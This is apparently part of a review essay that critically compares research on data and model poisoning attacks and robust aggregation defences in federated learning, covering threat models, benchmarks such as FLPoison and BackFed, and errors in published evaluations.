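- *Nobox offline data poisoning*. The attacker corrupts clients' data once, before training, and never sees the shared model. This doesn't require breaking into the software that does the training.
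- *Whitebox online model poisoning*. The attacker breaks into devices, reads the model whenever the server sends it to one of them, and rewrites their updates throughout training.

They reject the other combinations because an attacker who has broken into a device has no reason to stop at corrupting its data, and an attacker who can't see the model can't adapt the attack to it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues propose that an attacker could control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They support these figures by citing the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* and a document from a Google workshop, rather than measurements of real attacks. They also argue that model poisoning is expensive. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large network of infected phones, or compromise a popular app. They would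 also need to avoid malware scanners and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10% of the clients or more, but would probably control the server too.

The argument is persuasive for Gboard. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before the attacker had paid anyone to run them. But the cost depends on the number of devices and the ceiling is a percentage, so in a system with 10,000 clients the ceiling is one phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with only a few thousand clients as cross-device, and their cost argument does not rule out an attacker exceeding the ceiling in such a system.

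### What random selection does

In cross-device training, the server picks only a few clients for each round, so a small group of attackers is usually absent. In a round of 50 clients, the expected number of attackers is 50 times their share of the population. The table compares this with a round of 5,000 clients, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives as the upper end of the typical range.

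| Hostile share of clients | Expected attackers among 50 | Rounds of 50 with at least one | Expected attackers among 5,000 | Rounds of 5,000 with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | Almost all | 1,000 | Almost all |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 39% |

Whether larger rounds help the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. If the server limits the length of updates, an attacker's influence depends on their average share of the clients in a round, which is the same for small and large rounds. If the server takes a plain average, a single attacker can do unlimited damage in any round they join, so the risk depends on how often at least one is present. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to their attacks, except that model poisoning against the plain average did more damage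 as rounds grew. They credit random selection with making undefended training robust, but it would give much less protection in rounds of 5,000 clients.

### Results without a defence

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three tasks. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people, they split each person's data into ten parts to make 34,000 clients, 50 of which took part in each of 500 rounds. They divided CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server chose 25 clients per round for these two tasks.

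Their data poisoner flips labels and uses as many false examples as possible, because more examples produce a longer and more harmful update. Their model poisoner uses projected gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on honest data and then adjusts the length of the update to suit the aggregation rule. A plain average requires no such adjustment, so the attacker multiplies the update by a very large number such as $10^{20}$.

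The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for training with a plain average:

| Task | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These numbers should be read with caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the section describing the FEMNIST experiment, model poisoning lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points and data poisoning by about 5, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. In the introduction, the drops are 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning. The data poisoners in that experiment each held 20,000 false examples, about 1,000 times as many as an honest client had. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues call the effect of that much poisoned data negligible.

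It is also unclear how the paper simulated such small groups of attackers. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the clients is 3.4 clients, which is close enough to three, but it is half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR10. Even 0.1% is only one client on CIFAR10. The simulation may have drawn attackers at random with the right probability instead of fixing a group in advance, but the paper doesn't explain this.

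A bigger problem is how Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage. They compared the best accuracy the model reached in any round under attack with the best it reached without an attack. They also state that when the server combines updates by plain averaging, a single hostile client stops the model from learning anything further as soon as the server selects it. On FEMNIST, if 0.01% of clients were hostile, the server would select one about once in 200 rounds, so the chance of selecting at least one in 500 rounds is about 92%. In most runs, the attack should therefore have wrecked the model before training ended, but the measure recorded how accurate the model had been beforehand. An operator who noticed could go back to an earlier copy, but the same attacker might return. The measure therefore can't support their conclusion that the final model "converges with high accuracy".

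They call undefended cross-device training "highly robust", but this conflicts with their reason for studying untargeted attacks. They argue that a fall in FEMNIST accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system, that a competitor could profit from it, and that the operator might never notice because it couldn't know 85% was possible. By that standard, a loss of 3 points is already significant, and their own results without a defence include losses of 5, 9 and 10 points at fractions of compromised clients they consider realistic.

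### Results with simple defences

The evidence is much better when the server has a defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against attacks they designed for each rule. With attackers at or below the proposed ceilings, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three tasks. When 1% of clients were hostile, 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning, the loss was still below one point in most settings. An attacker who knows the norm-bounding threshold can still send an update of the maximum permitted length, so these attacks were adaptive in the sense of the third criterion.

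They also tested whether attackers could do more damage slowly. With 0.1% of clients poisoning the model over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. That loss fits the known weakness of norm bounding, that updates within the bound can add up over many rounds. The loss would also be serious by Shejwalkar and colleagues' standard for production systems, although it took ten times as many model poisoners as they consider realistic.

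Limiting how much data each client could use was an even simpler defense against data poisoning. When no client could use more than 100 times the average amount, label flipping had almost no effect, even with 10% of clients hostile. The server can't count a client's examples, but the training program on the phone can enforce the limit because the data poisoner in this threat model doesn't alter that program.

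Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that most systems don't need elaborate aggregation rules, partly because these rules can require a lot of computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons of whole models in a round of 5,000 updates. Another reason is that some of the rules reduce accuracy when clients' data differ. On CIFAR10, the plain average, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Switching from the plain average to Krum would therefore reduce accuracy far more than any of their realistic attacks did.

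The study leaves out backdoors, so none of this applies to them. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge, citing Wang and colleagues, that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even against the best available defences.

Their case is also weaker for cross-silo training. They simulated 50 organisations whose users submitted poisoned data, and found no effect even with a plain average, because honest users or honest organisations far outnumbered the bad ones. They didn't simulate an organisation that poisons the model directly, which they argue is impractical because partners are bound by contracts, maintain their systems professionally and would risk prosecution. This may well be true of most banks and hospitals. But one hostile organisation among 50 would make up 2% of the clients and take part in every round, so random client selection would offer no protection against it.

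### Fake clients

The cost argument applies only to attacks that take over existing phones. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) agree that an attacker is unlikely to take over a large share of the genuine clients in a system with millions of them, so they propose adding fake clients instead. The attacker first chooses a model that performs badly, such as one with random parameters. In each round, every fake client sends the difference between this model and the current shared model, multiplied by a large factor, which moves the shared model towards the bad one. The attacker needs no data and no access to genuine clients' updates. Cao and Gong report a significant loss of accuracy even when the server clips updates or uses a classical robust rule.

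In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) rank attackers by cost and impact. They judge that an attacker who uses fake clients needs the least knowledge and ability, and they call fake clients a realistic threat. Houmansadr also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, which assumes that production systems can keep such clients out.

Shejwalkar and colleagues stated that assumption openly. They wrote that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Attestation is a check that a client is a genuine device running the genuine software. The ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% therefore hold only if attestation works. If it fails, the attacker can simulate clients instead of buying or hijacking phones, and each extra client costs only as much as simulating it. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in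 *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, say that an attacker could do this on a laptop with an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They cite tools that could create fake devices, but no attempt to enrol them in a deployed system. Such an attempt, made with the operator's permission, would probably do more to settle the question than another simulation.

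### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also strengthened attacks by fake clients. They first measured why earlier attacks fail against defences, using handwritten digits and a trimmed mean, and found that the attackers often undid their own earlier changes. Each false update is meant to push every parameter up or down. In Cao and Gong's attack, more than 35% of these pushes changed direction from one round to the next. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% did so during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the attack was working, and more than 40% in the last 1,500, when the model recovered.

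Their attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this as follows:

1. Before training, the attacker picks a direction at random, up or down, for each parameter, and never changes it.
2. In each round, the attacker estimates how large honest clients' changes are from how the shared model last moved, and gives the false updates a similar pattern of sizes.
3. The attacker checks whether the attack is getting through by counting the parameters that have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, chance alone would produce about 500,000 matches, and more than 501,200 less than 1% of the time.
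4. If the count is no higher than chance would explain, a defence is probably discarding the updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

The attacker doesn't have to know which defence the server uses. Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five data sets against a plain average and eight defences, including norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. It raised the error rate by 16 to 91 points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. They then designed a defence that looks for clients whose updates always point the same way. The attacker got around it by reversing a small part of the direction in each round.

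These results undermine the claim that simple defences are enough, but only when attackers control a large share of the clients. The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so about 24 of the 144 clients in a typical round were fake. Xie and colleagues report that the attack also works with other shares of fake clients. With norm bounding and equal weights, however, attackers can push the model no further than their share of the clients, times the limit on update length, times the number of rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, that is about 833 times the limit for attackers with a sixth of the clients, 5 times the limit for those with 0.1%, and half the limit for those with 0.01%. Honest clients also pull the model the other way.

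PoisonedFL would also be hard to run with so few malicious clients. The attacker has to see the shared model in successive rounds, but with an average of 0.05 malicious clients selected per round, the server would send the model to none of them in 95% of rounds. The attack is therefore most worrying for systems with a few thousand clients and weak attestation, where an attacker could create several hundred fake clients. Reaching the same proportion in a system the size of Gboard would take 200 million fake clients.

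### Poisoning with correct data

In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) tried to address the objection about realism in a different way. Each hostile client chooses which of its correctly labelled examples to train on, favouring those the model finds hardest, but doesn't falsify data, labels or updates. The model fits these examples while its performance on everything else declines. Because the client has trained normally on real data, its update looks much like an honest client's.

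In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 10 were hostile and 10 took part in each round, the attack reduced a small network's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 59.1% to 39.8%. With 5 hostile clients, accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Robust rules reduced the damage from 10 hostile clients, but accuracy still fell by about 10 points with the trimmed mean and by 9 with either Krum or FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares updates with one it computes from a small clean data set.

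Liu and colleagues list the same accuracy without an attack, 59.1%, for every defence they tried. Robust rules usually lower accuracy even without an attack, as Krum did in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiment, so Liu and colleagues seem not to have measured this loss separately. Some of the loss they attribute to the attack may come from the defence.

*BadSampler* describes its settings as practical and credits them to *Back to the Drawing Board*. But its table allows data poisoning by up to 10% of clients, while the ceiling in the earlier paper is 0.1%. Even 0.1% may be too high for this attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed that many because corrupting data doesn't require changing the software on a device. The attacker in *BadSampler* replaces the part of the training program that selects examples. That requires much the same access as model poisoning, for which the ceiling is 0.01%.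 The attack still matters to theorists because it shows that harmful updates can come from entirely genuine data.

### Backdoors under less tidy conditions

Chen and colleagues extended the argument about realism to backdoors in a March 2026 preprint. They built a simulator called TFLlib and used it to run six published backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were hostile, and the server chose 10 clients at random for each round. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables.

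They compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, clients have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. FEMNIST is an exception on data, because its clients keep their own handwriting in both settings. In the practical setting, some classes are more common on some clients than on others, slower devices do less training, and some clients lose their connection before they can report.

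They also changed how to measure success. Researchers usually report the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong after the final round. Chen and colleagues average this share over the last tenth of training and report how much it fluctuates:

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T} a_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T}\left(a_t-\text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is a tenth of $T$, and $a_t$ is the attack's success rate after round $t$. BSA stands for backdoor specificity accuracy and BSV for backdoor specificity variance, although the formula for BSV gives a standard deviation. If a backdoor works on 90% of its inputs in half of these $R$ rounds and on 10% in the others, BSA is 50% and BSV is 40 points. Measuring only the final round would give 90% or 10%, depending on when training stopped. They also record accuracy on ordinary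 inputs over the same rounds, because a backdoor that harms the model's normal performance is likely to be noticed.

For untargeted attacks, they propose measuring the average loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training and how much it fluctuates. This would correct the main fault in Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure, because a model that an attacker ruined halfway through training would no longer be scored on its earlier accuracy.

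In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the data sets. In the practical setting, results varied much more. On Texas100, which contains hospital records, an attack using rare inputs, based on the work of Wang and colleagues, remained effective, while three others had far less success. On Purchase100, an attack that divides the trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one proportion of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion. More attackers didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR10 and on two text data sets, one of film reviews and one of news articles. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual experiments exaggerate the danger, but they don't dismiss it.

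The experiment is less realistic than they suggest. They call a hostile share of 1% to 10% practical, which is between 10 and 1,000 times the ceilings that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. With only 100 clients, they couldn't have tested a share below 1%. The simulated servers averaged the updates without any defence, so the results don't show which backdoors would survive even a limit on update length. The preprint omits the results for untargeted attacks, which it describes as incomplete, and leaves out details such as the triggers and how much of each hostile client's data was poisoned.

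It is also hard to tell why the attacks became weaker. Chen and colleagues credit both random selection and the differences between clients, but the two settings, as they define them, differ only in the second. Their practical threat model also rules out enlarging updates, because this harms ordinary accuracy. One of the six attacks, the model replacement of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, depends on enlargement. If Chen and colleagues ran it without that step, its poor results on the tables are unsurprising.

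They also underestimate how often attackers can act together. They argue that an attack lasting five rounds in a row is "almost impossible" when the server picks 10% of clients, because $0.1^5$ is one in 100,000. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be present each time. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 places in each round, the chance that at least one is present is

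$$1-\binom{90}{10}\bigg/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67$$

and $0.67^5$ is about 13%. Over 500 rounds, a run of five is almost certain to occur many times. With 5 attackers the chance for any given five rounds is about 1.2%. Their conclusion would be right at the fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, since 0.1% of clients would be present in all five rounds of 50 about three times in ten million. It is wrong for the larger shares that they tested.

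### The range that experiments have covered

The four sets of experiments differ so much in the number of attackers that their conclusions hardly contradict one another:

| Study | Clients | Chosen per round | Hostile share | Expected attackers per round | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% to 10% | 0.005 to 5 | Untargeted |
| Xie and colleagues, main experiments | 1,440 | 144 | 17% | 24 | Untargeted |
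| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 5% to 10% | 0.5 to 1 | Untargeted |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 1 | Backdoor |

For untargeted attacks, a simple length limit seems to be enough when attackers are very rare, but seems to fail when they make up a sixth of the clients and push consistently. The share at which it starts to fail is uncertain, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested larger shares only with attacks that PoisonedFL has since improved on. The uncertain range is wider for backdoors, because Chen and colleagues tested no attacker share below 1%, and Shejwalkar and colleagues tested lower shares but not backdoors.

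Filling this gap would take large simulations. If 0.01% of clients are hostile, researchers need 10,000 clients to include a single attacker, and with 50 clients per round, that attacker takes part once in 200 rounds on average. At that rate, even the FEMNIST experiment, with 34,000 clients and 500 rounds, would have selected an attacker only two or three times. The damage could then depend heavily on whether this happened early or late in training, so a reliable estimate would require many runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not report how much their accuracies varied across runs.

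## Audits of published evaluations and shared benchmarks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it in a simulation they designed themselves. They choose the data, how to divide it among clients and which attacks to run, and each choice can make the defence look better or worse than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined these choices in 50 papers and then re-tested three of the defences. The audit extends the argument of *Back to the Drawing Board* from attacks to defences, but it isn't an independent check on that argument, because two of the audit's five authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, also wrote the other paper.

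### Six weaknesses in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues looked for six weaknesses and estimated how common each one was:

| Weakness | Share of papers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% rely on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | The model may survive an attack because the task is easy |
| Clients whose data has the same distribution | About 50% | A false update is easier to spot among similar honest ones |
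| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | Attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| No cross-device test | 76% | A defence may cost too much at scale, or need records that phones can't supply |
| Only simple attacks | About 40% | Random noise or flipped labels may fail where a tailored attack would succeed |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | An average can hide the clients for whom the model has failed |

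Khan and colleagues argue that these weaknesses create a false sense of security. Easy data, similar clients and simple attacks do, but a slow algorithm may make a defence look weaker than it would be in practice, because attackers do more damage when training takes more rounds. A small simulation in which a fifth of the clients are hostile also exaggerates the danger to a system with a billion phones. A paper with several of these weaknesses could therefore overstate or understate how well a defence works.

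The percentages are less reliable than they seem. Khan and colleagues call the 50 papers "top-tier" but don't explain how they searched for them or what they left out. They cite 19 of the 50 as preprints, although some of these later appeared in journals or at major conferences. They also cite one of the 50, *Analyzing Federated Learning Through an Adversarial Lens*, as an attack elsewhere in their paper.

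The figure for MNIST seems to be mislabelled. According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but the paper's list contains just six of these, or 12%. About 70% of the papers use MNIST, usually alongside other data. MNIST accounts for a little over a quarter of all data set uses in the list, so the 30% may be a share of uses rather than papers. Khan and colleagues also say that the papers use only images, but at least six use text.

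The audit also doesn't separate old papers from new ones. At least five of the 50 date from 2018 or earlier, before *A Little Is Enough* and the stronger attacks that followed it, so they could not have included those attacks. The most recent is from 2023. The counts therefore describe the literature available to a practitioner in 2023, but they don't show whether researchers have become more careful.

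### The trimmed mean

Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences that work in different ways: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which detects malicious clients; and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. In most of the experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. Khan and colleagues kept the 20% so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones, although they argue that an attacker could hardly control so many devices in a large system.

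The version of Fang and colleagues' attack tailored to the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST, but by up to 50% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean protects against the attack.

Khan and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to MNIST being "intrinsically robust", but their other results show that the robustness depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. The drop was small with federated averaging, in which clients take many training steps between reports. The digits are easy to learn, so this fast training finishes before the attackers have achieved much. With FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient per round, the same attack reduced MNIST accuracy from 92% to 80%.

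How the data was divided among clients also made a large difference. Researchers who use a public data set have to split it among simulated clients, and they commonly use one of two methods. The method Fang and colleagues used puts clients in groups and gives everyone in a group a similar mix of classes and a similar amount of data. The Dirichlet method, named after a probability distribution, gives each client its own random mix and amount. Khan and colleagues compared both methods with FEMNIST, whose clients are real people with their own handwriting, and found that the Dirichlet split resembled FEMNIST more closely.

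They then tested the trimmed mean on FashionMNIST, a data set of small clothing images, using each method's most uneven split of the data among clients. With the grouped clients, the attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75%. With Dirichlet clients, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and a stronger attack from *Manipulating the Byzantine* lowered it to 51%. With the same defence, data set and share of attackers, the loss ranged from 9 to 35 percentage points. Two papers could therefore accurately describe their clients' data as heterogeneous and still reach opposite conclusions about the trimmed mean.

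### FLDetector and an adaptive attack

FLDetector assumes that an honest client's updates change predictably as the model changes. For each client $i$ in round $t$, the server predicts

$$\hat{\Delta}_{i,t} = \Delta_{i,t-1} + H_t\,(G_{t-1} - G_{t-2})$$

Here $\Delta_{i,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $G_{t-1} - G_{t-2}$ is the latest change in the shared model, and $H_t$ is an estimate of how updates respond to such changes. The server compares the prediction with the update it receives and averages the error over several rounds. It then groups the clients by error, removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

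Khan and colleagues first made the task slightly harder by adding noise to the images or labels. FLDetector still caught every malicious client on MNIST and FashionMNIST and flagged no honest ones, but on FEMNIST it missed every malicious client. The researchers suggest that honest updates differ widely on FEMNIST because people's handwriting varies so much, which makes a false update harder to detect.

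Khan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. The malicious clients make the same prediction as the server and send updates that differ from that prediction by no more than an honest client's normally would. The attack was tested on four data sets with two training algorithms, and with between 5% and 20% of clients malicious. Some malicious clients escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations (the paper's table shows two exceptions, although its text gives only one). With federated averaging, FLDetector never caught more than a third of the malicious clients.

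With FedSGD, FLDetector caught more attackers but also removed many honest clients. On FashionMNIST with 20% of clients malicious, it missed 30% of them and removed 62% of the honest ones. In the two combinations where it caught every attacker, both on CIFAR10, it removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients. Such a defence might harm an operator more than the attack would.

This is the kind of test the third criterion calls for, but it is incomplete. Khan and colleagues report how many attackers escaped detection but not how much accuracy the model lost. An update that stays close to the server's prediction may do little harm, in which case the defence has limited the attackers without catching them. The attack also requires a lot of knowledge, because the malicious clients use every client's prediction errors to decide how far to deviate. The results on FEMNIST add little, since FLDetector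 had already missed every attacker there.

### FedRecover

FedRecover is for an operator who has discovered an attack and identified the attackers. Retraining from scratch without them would work, but the honest clients would have to repeat all their work. FedRecover instead stores every update from the original training. It then repeats the training without the attackers, estimating most of the honest updates from the stored ones and only occasionally asking clients for exact updates.

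On MNIST, this restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10, the recovered models remained 11 and 19 points below the originals. The estimates get worse as tasks get harder and as clients' data diverge.

FedRecover compared even less favourably with plain retraining. In one experiment, it used exact updates in about 40 of 200 rounds and reached about 76% accuracy, while a new model trained for just 40 rounds, with the same amount of communication, reached about 80%. FedRecover seems useful mainly when the original algorithm is slow, because retraining then takes much longer. It also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for MNIST, one of the smallest tasks in the field.

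FedRecover also depends on the attackers having been identified. When Khan and colleagues assumed that the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 30% of honest ones, the recovered FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy. This was only one percentage point above the attacked model's 66%, compared with 82% without an attack.

FedRecover and FLDetector do not suit cross-device training, because they need a history of each client's updates and a phone may take part only once. They could still help in cross-silo training, for example among a group of hospitals, and Khan and colleagues accept that setting as legitimate.

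### A large simulation and the individual client

To test a larger system, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. The server took a plain average of the updates. An attack by 20% of the users did serious harm, but an attack by a small minority did none. The paper gives the largest share that did no harm as 5% in one place and 2% in another.

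Khan and colleagues conclude that the plain average is robust at this scale, but their experiment doesn't show this, because they tested it against an attack that is weak by their own standard. They used the attack of Fang and colleagues, which is designed to get past rules that discard outliers. A plain average discards nothing, so an attacker could send an update of any size. If 1% of users were hostile, at least one would be present in about 40% of rounds, or nearly 600 rounds during training. The server's optimiser rescales each step, which might limit the effect of a huge update, but Khan and colleagues don't report testing this.

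Their argument about individual clients is better supported. Under attack, the trimmed mean gave an overall accuracy of 66% on FEMNIST, but most clients had a lower accuracy than that. In another experiment, they made one class in CIFAR10 ten times as common as each of the others. The attacked model still did fairly well on the common class, so its overall accuracy was 48% even though its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27%. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would miss much of the damage to rare classes, and so to the clients who hold them.

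### FLPoison

Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences out of 50. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead used a shared benchmark, FLPoison, to run 15 attacks and 17 defences through the same experiments. They tested every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR10, with similar and with uneven data across clients, and with either one training step per round or several local passes through the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

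Each simulation had a few dozen clients, all of which took part in every round. According to the published settings, 24 of 50 clients were attackers in some runs and 4 of 20 in others. The table gives averages over the attacks of each type. The targeted attacks include backdoors and deliberate mislabelling. "Success" is the share of targeted inputs that the model got wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

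| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
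| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLAME, which was designed to stop backdoors, was the most consistent defence across both types of attack. It groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, limits the length of the updates in it and adds noise. FLTrust did best against model poisoning, along with DnC, which removes the updates that deviate most along the main direction of variation. But FLTrust let 46% of targeted attacks through on CIFAR10, and DnC let 53% through on MNIST.

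Krum and its relatives were designed to protect against clients that send arbitrary updates, but on MNIST all three did worse than a plain average against such clients. They did much better against targeted attacks. In these experiments the attackers poisoned about a third of each batch of training data, which probably made their updates different enough for Krum to reject.

Some of the poor results are due to the number of attackers. Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ clients, where $f$ is the number of attackers, so with 24 attackers it needs at least 51 clients, and these runs had 50. Bulyan would need at least 99. In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50 clients. Krum's accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35%, FLAME's by about 20%, and FLTrust's and DnC's by about 1%.

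Bucketing, which averages small groups of updates first, had the lowest average accuracy of any defence under model poisoning, at 38.5% on MNIST. Here too, the settings ruled out success. If 20 clients include four attackers, buckets of two leave ten inputs, and Krum needs more than ten to withstand four hostile inputs. Under the targeted attacks, bucketing reached only 48.4% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for a plain average. These attacks are supposed to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, so the defence itself, or the way Zhang and colleagues configured it, probably caused much of the loss.

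### Disagreement about easy data and simple attacks

FLPoison's results don't support two of the rules that Khan and colleagues draw from their audit. They regard MNIST as too robust to be a useful test, but in FLPoison several attacks did more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR10. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR10. The Min-Max attack lowered it by 35 points on MNIST and about 6 on CIFAR10. The MNIST and CIFAR10 runs used different neural networks and perhaps different proportions of attackers, so the choice of dataset alone may not explain the gap.

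Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affects federated training, help reconcile these findings. They agree that MNIST results can overstate how well a method generalises to harder images, because the ten digits are balanced and easy to tell apart. But they also describe models trained on MNIST as very sensitive to clients with wrong labels. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, though failure there is still informative.

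Khan and colleagues also criticise tests that use only simple attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of an update. In FLPoison, however, these two attacks and that of Fang and colleagues were among the strongest on average across 17 defences. Some of those defences cannot reliably reject a large, crude update. Rules such as the median easily stop such updates but may admit a subtle one, so a defence needs to be tested against both kinds.

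Averages are a poor summary of security because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. A defence that keeps accuracy at 95% against seven attacks and lets it fall to 10% against an eighth has an average accuracy of about 84%, but an attacker who knows the defence will reduce accuracy to 10%. Zhang and colleagues ranked the defences by averages and didn't tailor an attack to each one, so even FLAME and FLTrust have passed tests only against existing attacks.

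With uneven data, FLTrust was the only defence whose average accuracy under model poisoning stayed near 80%. The next best averaged about 66%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for this setting. FLTrust's result is consistent with the limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved, because that limit applies to rules that use only the clients' messages, and FLTrust also uses clean data held by the server. In FLPoison, this data had the same distribution as the clients' data. *BackFed* rejects the assumption that the server has such data as unrealistic and contrary to the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. That may be too strict, because an organiser could buy a small sample or ask volunteers for one, although the sample would have to resemble data that the organiser has never seen.

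### Errors in the code

Auditors can't find mistakes in a paper's software by reading only the paper. Dao and colleagues found several such mistakes when they collected published backdoor attacks for *BackFed*. Most of the attacks added the trigger, the visual mark that activates the backdoor, after the program had rescaled the image, although a real attacker would have to put it in the original image. The code for an attack called A3FL allowed pixel values that no valid input could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker.

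Other errors affected the comparisons themselves. 3DFed, which presents another attack, tested it against a defence called DeepSight, but used a version of DeepSight that calculated distances wrongly and so missed malicious updates it should have caught. The code for an attack called Neurotoxin used the same data to plant the backdoor and to measure its success, so the results can't show whether the backdoor works on new inputs.

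Dao and colleagues also found that researchers use the same words for different experiments. In some papers, attackers take part in a single round and enlarge their updates. In others, one attacker takes part at fixed intervals, or all the attackers take part in every round for a while. Some researchers weight clients by how much data they hold and others weight them equally, though both call the method federated averaging. Papers also differ on whether the malicious clients all hold the same poisoned data. Few researchers mention this, though Dao and colleagues found that it had a large effect on how well a backdoor works and how long it lasts.

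### Several standards at once

Researchers have responded with software that makes experiments easier to repeat. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a library of robust aggregation rules and attacks in which a single file specifies the whole experiment. *BackFed* includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, and covers both text and images. It also simulates clients in parallel, which made it more than seven times as fast as FLPoison with 100 clients per round. This speed could help with the very large simulations needed to study rare attackers.

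FLPoison, BackFed and TFLlib don't yet amount to a shared benchmark. Their setups differ, so a researcher with a new defence can still pick the framework in which it does best. FLPoison and BackFed both use CIFAR10 images, but FLPoison has every client take part in every round, while BackFed typically selects 10 of 100. BackFed also continues training for 300 rounds after an attack to see whether the backdoor fades, and it doesn't allow the server any clean data. Chen and colleagues made different choices again for TFLlib in 2026.

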